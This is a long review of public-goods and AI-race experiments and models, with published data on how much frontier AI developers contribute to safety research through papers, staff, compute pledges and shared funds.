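*Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) provides the best-known evidence for the rival account. Each participant filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. The tables could determine what participants were paid, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Many of the conditional cooperators gave slightly less than they expected from the others. In a group of such people, contributions will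 fall over time even if there are no outright free-riders.

Burton-Chellew (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, argues instead that people who seem from such tables to be matching others out of fairness have misunderstood how to maximize their income. A selfish person who wrongly thinks that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give will fill in the table like a fair-minded one. The evidence is that people also match the contributions of computers, which cannot benefit.

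*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) then tested the two accounts without disguising the game. All 616 participants, in Switzerland, received the standard instructions and played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 units each and m = 0.4. The groups differed only in what they saw after each round.

When players saw only their own earnings, contributions fell from 49% to 18%, or by 3.6 percentage points a round. When they saw only what the others had given, contributions fell from 47% to 29%, or by 1.9 points a round, which was not significantly faster than in groups that saw nothing. Adding earnings to the display of others' contributions made the decline significantly faster, although it should have made no difference to players who understood the rules, since they could already have calculated their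 earnings exactly.

The comparison closest to the question of hidden contributions is between players who saw only their earnings and players who saw both earnings and contributions. The two groups declined at practically the same rate. (The players without contribution figures could have worked out the group's total from their earnings, so this is a test of hiding who gave what.)

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also found that many participants were confused. Before the main game, 82% gave something to a group of computers, which only cost them money, and 72% answered incorrectly when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give. When asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% to help the group.

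This is strong evidence that learning drives much of the decline, but it does not rule out the other motives. The 40% who chose fairness or the group's success are a large minority, even if some of them described their motives too generously. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* takes the opposite side. It describes an experiment in which some participants had the optimal strategies explained to them and others received only the standard instructions, and it concludes that confusion cannot explain the pattern of contributions. People's willingness to pay to punish free-riders is also hard to explain if everyone is trying to maximize their own income.

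Estimates of confusion depend heavily on the method. According to Burton-Chellew and West, early studies classed about half of participants as confused, while later ones that used contribution tables classed only 4–10% that way. The conditional-cooperation account also has problems. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) found that participants' falling expectations of one another did not fully explain the decline. Participants also became less willing to match others' contributions as they gained experience.

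### Punishing people on faulty evidence

None of the groups in those experiments could punish anyone in particular. Fehr and Gächter found that visibility had a much larger effect when players could. When players could see each person's contribution and pay to reduce that person's earnings, more than four-fifths of those in fixed groups contributed everything in the last round. The penalty apparently has to reduce earnings. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports that criticism alone is less effective than costly punishment over time, and suggests that people get used to signals that never affect their payoffs.

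Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, studied the effect of mistakes in the record of contributions. Groups of three played 50 rounds. Some groups saw an accurate record. In others, a player who had contributed had a 10% chance of appearing to have given nothing. At that rate, if all three players contribute, at least one of them will wrongly appear to have given nothing in 27% of rounds.

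With accurate records, groups did better the more severely they could punish, even after subtracting the cost of the punishments. With faulty records, ordinary punishment left groups worse off than no punishment, while severe punishment raised contributions only enough to leave groups roughly as well off as they would have been without it.

An industry scheme that named and penalized developers for low contributions would have the same difficulty. Its records would probably be wrong more than 10% of the time, because it is hard to tell safety compute from capability compute.

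### When players know different things about the good

In all these games m is a fixed number, even if some players don't know it. AI developers are unsure how much a line of safety research is worth, and each may have private evidence about it. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, studied a game with both features. In each of ten rounds, three players each had one token to give or keep, and m was equally likely to be 1.1 or 0. Each player received a private hint, "High" or "Low", that was right 80% of the time. In one version, players could then send one another unverifiable messages saying which hint they had received.

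Participants reported their hints truthfully 89% of the time when the hint was Low and 98% of the time when it was High. A selfish player should always say "High", since this encourages the others to give and commits the sender to nothing, so everyone should ignore the messages. Yet 83.5% of decisions followed the majority of the three pieces of information a player had, even when this meant going against the player's own hint.

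This majority rule is also the best one for the group. If two hints out of three are High, the expected value of m is 0.88. Giving a token then costs the giver a net 0.12 but returns 2.64 to the three players combined. If two are Low, the expected m is 0.22, and a token worth 1 returns only 0.66 to the group. Honest messages let people give only when it was worthwhile for the group.

Cox and Stoddard then made lying more profitable. In the original game, a player with a Low hint could expect to gain about 14% of the endowment by misreporting the hint, if the others were honest and followed the majority. Less accurate hints raised this gain to about 28%, and a narrower range of values for m raised it to about 26%. Both changes led to significantly more lying and made communication less useful. Contributions had held steady across the ten rounds of the original game with messages, but they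 tended to fall after these changes.

Players also became less willing to give in later rounds after a groupmate acted suspiciously, by reporting a High hint and then giving nothing when the other two had not both reported Low. In the original game, the odds that a player would follow a favourable majority fell by about three-quarters after this happened. The nearest equivalent among developers would be a company that publicly calls a safety problem urgent and then funds none of the work on it.

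### From volunteers to companies

Group size is one of the better matches, since many of these experiments used three or four players and there are only a handful of frontier developers. But participants are usually anonymous and may never meet again, whereas developers follow one another's work for years and hire one another's staff.

Participants in the 2013 experiment earned about £12 on average, which is not comparable to what a company has at stake. Burton-Chellew and Guérin say that raising the stakes has generally had little effect in studies, but the sums in those studies are still tiny by a company's standards. On the television game show *Golden Balls*, pairs of contestants decided whether to split a prize or try to take it all. In *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, Burton-Chellew and West (2012) found that contestants cooperated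 less when the prize was larger. This was a single decision between two people, so it is only a hint about how companies might behave over years.

Payoff-based learning fits developers poorly, mainly because their feedback is slow and unclear. Players in the black box saw their earnings immediately, yet in the harder versions they learned nothing measurable in 16 rounds. A developer that sets its safety budget once a year would need 16 years to get as much practice. It also cannot observe the return on its research, because when no disaster happens, it cannot tell whether the research prevented one. If only trial and error guided developers, their contributions would probably stay close to where they started.

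Developers do not have to rely on trial and error, however, because they know far more about their situation than a black box player. They know who the other players are and that rivals can use what they publish. They can also hire people to work out whether publishing would benefit them. But they don't have a reliable value for m, so they are more like Cox and Stoddard's players than like people in a black box or people who know all the numbers. The match is still imperfect because Cox and Stoddard's players knew the odds, and nobody can state the odds that a new alignment method will prevent a catastrophe.

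Developers can also talk to one another, unlike the participants in most of the experiments. Cox and Stoddard report that in earlier experiments people contributed more when they could speak face to face or chat freely, but not when they could only send numbers or announce how much they intended to give. This is mildly discouraging for a scheme in which developers only declare their planned safety spending.

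The hardest difference to assess is that companies are organizations. A budget passes through researchers who may care a great deal about safety, managers who have products to ship and a board that answers to investors. A company may be less confused than a student in the first round, but whether it is less fair-minded depends on who wins the internal argument, and experiments on individuals cannot settle that. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, at least studied people in a competitive environment, and found that those with information about their own payoffs cooperated less in the long run. If companies behave similarly, knowing more accurately what safety research earns would not necessarily lead them to do more of it.

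There is therefore no reason to expect developers to start by contributing 49% of their resources, or 30% of them to be free-riders. The finding that contributions can collapse even when everyone can see them is more robust, because it is a counterexample to the claim that free-riding requires secrecy, and a counterexample does not need to resemble the AI industry closely. The damage done by faulty records probably carries over too, since innocent companies would have as much reason as innocent students to resent a penalty. The tendency to misreport more when lying is more profitable probably also carries over, although companies might respond to that incentive more strongly than people who dislike lying.

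These experiments provide very little evidence about which developer would contribute least. Burton-Chellew and West included only games in which every player had the same endowment, costs and benefits, so their 237 games cannot test whether players with less at stake or higher costs free-ride more. The remaining differences are between the people playing. Conditional cooperators give less if they expect less from others, but an outsider cannot see what a company expects.

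Understanding of the game is a more promising predictor. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's first test with computers, 69% of the players who later correctly identified the most profitable contribution gave something, compared with 86% of everyone else. In the second test, after the main game, the figures were 49% and 77%. If developers behave the same way, the company that has calculated its return from sharing research most carefully would be the most likely to contribute nothing, but only if sharing really does lose money. Burton-Chellew and West examined 10 games in which giving was profitable. People began by contributing just 66%, and the confused players were the ones who missed out on profit by giving too little. A developer that shared too little because it hadn't noticed that publishing earned it recruits and goodwill would be making the same mistake.

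## The race to lead as a rival explanation

In the games described so far, a player who gives nothing keeps its own money but wins nothing at the other players' expense. AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors, so a developer that spends less time and computing power on safety may also overtake a rival that spends more. This gives it a second reason to neglect safety, besides free-riding. Competition for a prize that one developer wins at the others' expense, such as market leadership, is called a contest.

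The payoff formula can include both free-riding and the race to lead. Suppose that for each unit a player spends on safety, it also loses market share worth c, and its rivals gain exactly that amount. The player then gives up 1 + c per unit and gets back m + b, where b is the private benefit. With the earlier values of m = 0.4 and b = 0.7, a player gains 0.1 per unit when c is 0, so it gives everything. When c is 0.2, it loses 0.1 per unit and gives nothing. The efficient total stays the same, because the rivals gain what the player loses.

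A contest can also cause developers to neglect safety work when there is nothing to free-ride on. If m is 0 and b is 1.1, safety work benefits only the developer that does it, but no developer does any when c is 0.2. A government that paid developers for the benefits their research brought to others would pay nothing in this case, and the neglect would continue.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

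Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early formal model of such a contest, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) set out its rules in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Each competitor has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the competitor with the highest score wins and builds the technology. If the winner's safety is 0.7, the technology has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a disaster leaves every competitor with nothing, so a competitor may prefer a rival's success to a disaster.

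Suppose two competitors have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, both know this, and each cares only about winning. The runner-up is willing to cut its safety to zero, so the leader can maintain a safety level of only about 0.1 without losing its lead, and the risk of disaster is 90%. If the runner-up valued the leader's success half as much as its own, it would be less willing to cut its own safety, and the leader could maintain a level of 0.2.

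Nobody free-rides in this model, because only the winner's own safety affects the risk. The runner-up neglects safety most but builds nothing, so the danger comes from the leader, which has cut back on safety to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result was that the danger rises as fierce rivals learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. The table applies the paper's rules to two competitors that care only about winning, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

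| What each competitor knows | Risk if capabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 | Risk if they are 0.9 and 0.1 | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only its own | 55% | 55% | 67% |
| Both | 90% | 20% | 67% |

A competitor that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's chooses a safety level of 0.5. One that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so a leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.45 whatever its rival's capability. Revealing both capabilities raises the risk if they are close and lowers it if they are far apart. These effects cancel on average in this case, but Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing both capabilities was more dangerous than knowing only one's own over much of the range they studied.

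Emery and colleagues traced that result to two extreme assumptions, one of which is that the tiniest lead guarantees victory. In their own two-competitor model, a higher score only improves the odds of winning. Close rivals then gain less by cutting corners, and public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. Disclosure is more dangerous only when small leads are highly decisive.

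The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, the risk rose, partly because losers tend to be weaker competitors that take fewer precautions. The rest of the increase came from free-riding, since each competitor now relied on the other's precautions. A version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024.

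All of this concerns hidden capabilities. Under a scheme that revealed what developers spend on safety research but not how advanced their models were, close rivals would not learn that they were close.

### Speed, safety and the number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

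When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a firm 100, and its rivals' race already carries a 60% risk of one. If the firm stays out, it expects to lose 60. If joining raises the risk to 61% but adds a chance at the prize worth 5 on average, it expects to lose 56, so it joins even though it would prefer that no firm raced.

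In this model, extra resources per firm always speed up the race. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because a firm then has enough for both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, they increase the risk.

An earlier model by one of the same economists reaches a different conclusion about the effect of adding players. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete through an activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional players make everyone less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which activity levels can be an equilibrium. But all players choose the same level in equilibrium, even if they value the prize differently, so an outsider could not tell from their activity which one is the most reckless.

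### How much of the race comes from the contest

Gan puts numbers on the two motives, though for speed and not for safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, so each month of delay removes some hazard, meaning the risk of catastrophe per month, added up over the whole period. Gan calculates how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. This hurdle is

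N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end of the period. The formula comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by arriving a month sooner:

1. It receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth r.
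2. It takes some of the chance of winning from its rivals, which is worth κ × (N − 1) × π / N.
3. It adds to the danger, but its own models account for only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so it counts only one Nth of what the industry would count if everyone sped up together.

The hurdle is the gains multiplied by N, which puts them on the same scale as the industry's full hazard. If a common rule set the same pace for everyone, nobody could get ahead and all the hazard would count, so the hurdle would be only r.

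The baseline has three developers, with r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. At that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

| What drives the developers' choices | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
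| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months if the developers race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement from the common rule. Removing the shared-hazard problem first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards then accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including its gain in the contest.

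These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and do not measure the AI industry. The 75% full-speed probability comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a probability of 25% instead, the contest accounts for 69% of the improvement if it goes first, 20% if it goes second and 44% on average, so shared hazard becomes the larger cause. Gan also chose κ so that racing developers would spend exactly half their compute on capability research. The model therefore attributes to the contest whatever discounting and shared hazard cannot explain, including any racing that occurs because developers underestimate the danger.

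Gan fixes safety effort at 5% of compute and studies speed, so the model does not measure under-contribution to shared safety research. Shared hazard resembles free-riding because a developer bears only part of the harm from its own haste and benefits when others slow down. But no developer in the model decides whether to fund research that its rivals could use.

In the model, requiring every racing developer to spend 25% of its compute on safety would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, all that remains. Adding a common rule on speed to the safety requirement would lower the probability to 4.1%.

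Gan also varies how much knowledge safety research produces, which is closer to what shared research would do. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. They speed up instead, and the risk falls only to 66%. A developer that shares a good safety method would therefore help, but its rivals would cancel part of the benefit by going faster.

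Restraint by a single developer achieves less than a common rule. If one slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls to 57%. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a convincing commitment by one company also leads its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can instead make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each developer keeps regardless of who wins.

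### Restraint between two developers

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking developers would hold back without a rule requiring it. In their model, each developer can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. A disaster that would end both developers' profits is possible only when the more advanced developer is above the level that current safety knowledge can handle. A developer's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β.

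In this example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, and the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the safe level. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cut-offs, (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1. Below 0.5, the developers cannot sustain permanent restraint, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Above 1, restraint is still an equilibrium, but a race in which both always go at full speed is not.

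In the restrained equilibrium, a developer that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits if it is not already too far above the safe level. Catching up adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the more advanced developer. An outsider who compared their speeds would probably blame the follower, although it is doing what the equilibrium requires.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. If each developer learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, 12 months after developing it, then with g at 0.5 a developer that races in secret gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes no difference if the hazard is low, because restraint fails anyway, or if it is high enough, because restraint holds whatever the delay. At hazards in between, restraint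 is possible only if the delay is short. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay at which restraint holds is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

Safety knowledge in this model comes from outside and nobody pays for it, so the model cannot be used to predict who would fund safety research. It does include a benefit of that research that Gan's model lacks, which is that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. Developers can then advance faster without danger, so they give up less by holding back.

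Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that danger need not restrain a race, however large it is. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% whichever of two sides deploys AGI first, and each side loses D in a disaster. If the technology works, the first to deploy wins V and the second gets nothing. Going first is then worth 0.7V − 0.3D and going second is worth −0.3D. The difference is 0.7V regardless of D, so both sides hurry.

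Tan and Fudenberg and Koh disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting avoids nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the rival may wait too. If Tan's assumption is right, Olson's argument that those with the most at stake contribute most does not apply to the timing of deployment, because a developer with a great deal to lose would be no more willing to wait than one with little.

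### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

Free-riding and contests can also create opposing incentives. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two developers that can each release a model now or wait. A release shows whether the model is safe, and the developer can withdraw it if it is not. A developer that waits can run its own tests, which are less reliable, and observe its rival's release. The two models use similar methods, so a failure in one suggests that the other may be unsafe. But the first to release gains a larger market share.

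If the advantage of going first is strong, both developers may release earlier than would maximize their joint profit. But if their own tests are poor and each could learn a lot from the other's release, each may prefer to let the other take the risk. Too few models then reach the market in the first period, even when joint profit would be highest if both released. As the probability that a model is unsafe rises, the problem changes from premature release to too much waiting. When the risk is high enough, neither developer releases, which is also what they would choose together.

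The free-rider here is the developer that waits. It contributes no information about safety and learns from whether its rival's release succeeds or causes harm. An outsider would find it hard to tell this delay from a sincere decision to test for longer.

Some races have more than one equilibrium. Each developer would wait if it expected the other to wait, but releases early because it expects the other to release early. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

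### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers play companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, which the two split if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

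The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no public good and nothing to free-ride on. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 7 units. But a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 units.

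The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference. They added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

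The strongest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In a simple version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each step ahead instead raised the odds by about 19%. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but not significantly so. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

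The experiment shows that many people will take large risks to win when only they would suffer if they failed, but it is poor evidence that the developer in second place will be the careless one.

### Which developer each account blames

| Account | Who neglects safety most |
|---|---|
| Free-riding with unequal stakes | The developer with the least to lose |
| Armstrong and colleagues' race, with capabilities known | The runner-up, though a leader with a close rival causes the danger |
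| Emery and colleagues | Close rivals, if they know they are close, and weaker competitors |
| Fudenberg and Koh | In a restrained equilibrium, nobody, although the follower moves fastest |
| Choi and colleagues | Both developers if they rush, or the one that waits if it is free-riding |
| Polborn | Nobody in particular, since all behave alike |
| Gan | Nobody in particular, since the developers are identical |

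Some of these predictions overlap. Free-riding predicts that a small developer just behind the leaders will neglect safety because it has little at stake, and the contest predicts the same because it has a strong reason to hurry. Evidence that it did so would not show which was the cause.

The earlier example of developers A, B and C, with stakes of 6, 3 and 1, offers a better test if A and B are level in the race and C is far behind. The free-riding explanation predicts that A will pay for the shared research while B and C pay nothing. The contest explanation predicts that A and B will both cut back on safety, while C has less reason to because it has little chance of winning. A is therefore the developer to watch, because it is a leader with a great deal to lose and a close rival.

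The type of safety work can also help to separate the two explanations. A developer that free-rides on shared research still has its own reasons to make its products safe, so it need not do less safety work on its own models. In a race, any safety work that takes time or compute sets a developer back, whether or not it publishes the results. A developer that does a lot of safety work on its own models but shares very little of it may therefore fear helping its rivals, and lack of time is probably not the only reason.

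The timing of cuts to safety research is a third clue. A developer that cuts its research soon after a rival publishes a useful method may be free-riding or avoiding duplicate work. If the cut follows a rival's release of a stronger model, the race to lead is the more likely reason.

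## What AI developers are known to contribute

Determining whether free-riding or the race to lead better explains under-contribution requires figures for what each developer contributes, and no developer publishes a full set. Outsiders have counted papers, estimated staff numbers, compared companies' pledges with their later actions and graded their safety practices. Paper counts are the closest of these to a measure of shared safety research, because any rival can read the papers.

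### Publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) analyzes 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. An AI model, Gemini Flash 3, estimated from the titles alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Items counted as safety research if their estimated probability of being about safety was at least 50%.

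In one analysis, the share of posts about safety rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author had expected Anthropic to look much better than OpenAI, but concluded that someone judging only by recent output might rank the two equally.

The author warns against comparing the companies too closely. A post on a company's website means something different from an entry in an index of papers, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. Anthropic's decline might mean only that its product teams have started to write more. The count also left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where it publishes many safety results.

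The safety share of a developer's published research can also mislead, because developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models stronger. If a developer stopped publishing capability research, its safety share would rise even if it did no more safety research.

Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition that includes reliability, and classified papers by their abstracts as well as their titles. Of the 1,178 safety and reliability papers they counted, 383 came from the five companies and 795 from the six universities. They also divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By that measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'.

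Citation counts are a closer measure of contribution in the game's sense than paper counts, because a citation suggests that somebody used the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities, although only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than each of the universities.

The data have gaps that affect the ranking of companies. Strauss and colleagues collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so they probably undercount Meta's research. They also appear to have missed OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total citations for generative AI research by almost three-quarters.

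Published AI research of all kinds seems to have declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons. They add that the company had changed from a pure research organization into the developer of Google's Gemini models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a newer count, limited to technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI. The count excludes capability research, papers on hallucinations and the documents developers publish to describe new models.

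| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's safety output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, but the January analysis found that safety research fell as a share of its publications over the same period. Both findings can be right if Anthropic's other publications grew even faster. The number of safety papers matters more than the share for the public goods game, because rivals can use twenty papers regardless of what else Anthropic publishes.

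The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list, which runs to July 2025. The Institute's staff extended it and searched for work by xAI, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Stein-Perlman and the staff may have used different criteria for what to include, so small changes after mid-2025 mean little.

A zero in this table means that the Institute found no qualifying research, but the developer may still contribute in other ways. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral release model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so outside researchers can study and modify the models. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training. These releases help safety researchers, but they also let anyone try to remove a model's safeguards, so it is unclear whether they improve safety overall.

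### Staff

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. The column describes its figures as "a rough estimate".

Mentat points out that the estimate doesn't define a safety role. Alignment researchers, content moderators and policy staff do very different jobs, and only some of them produce work other developers could use. The average also hides a wide range, since reports put xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200.

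If those two figures come from the same tally, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have only about 170 safety staff. Yet they published three times as many papers as OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's count. OpenAI's staff may do more unpublished work, or the estimate may include different jobs at different companies.

The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai said its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's refusals. It has no papers in the count, so it appears to do safety work on its own models without sharing much research.

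### Compute and the 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Gan cites the pledge as a forerunner of current proposals to reserve compute for safety.

OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team's compute allocation had never come close to 20%.

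If that report is right, OpenAI contributed less than it pledged. This is one of the few cases in which an outsider can measure a named developer against a definite benchmark, but judging developers by their own pledges penalizes those that make ambitious ones.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of the company's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If the pledge referred to the 2023 capacity, 20% of it was about 20,600 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 total. The share would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

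Gan quotes Anthropic's 2026 securities filing, in which the company states that demand for compute has historically exceeded the capacity available to it. A chip used for safety research is therefore one that Anthropic could have used to serve customers or train a stronger model. But the passages Gan quotes do not separate safety research from other research.

Gan also reports that, according to its 2026 accounts, one frontier developer used at least 73% of its compute spending for purposes other than serving paying customers. That share could include capability research, safety research and internal use, so it is far too broad to use as an estimate of safety spending.

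A more informative figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week in July 2026. By comparison, Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their category is wider because it includes ethical use, and their target is for budgets rather than compute, but the gap is large enough that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

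### Money for outside research

The clearest example of a common pool is the AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as an initiative of more than $10 million, and the Forum's *Annual Report* gives a figure of $12 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the fund, along with three foundations and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn.

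The fund began in October 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second round in November 2025. One grant paid for a set of 322 questions that tests whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so it is close to the public good in the game.

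The fund is tiny compared with what its supporters spend on AI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The fund's $12 million would cover about two hours of that spending. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. If the split were the same in 2026, the fund would cover about four hours of OpenAI's research and development compute.

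The Frontier Model Forum lists the fund's supporters but does not state how much each gave, so the list does not show which of the four companies contributed least. Amazon and Meta have seats on the Forum's board but are not listed as supporters. Both joined the Forum after the fund had started, so their absence from the list is not clear evidence of free-riding.

Developers also support outside researchers on their own. The Future of Life Institute found these examples:

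- OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute created.
- Google DeepMind runs a safety research fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, though this figure comes from a third-party website.
- Anthropic funds four-month fellowships in which its staff supervise safety projects.
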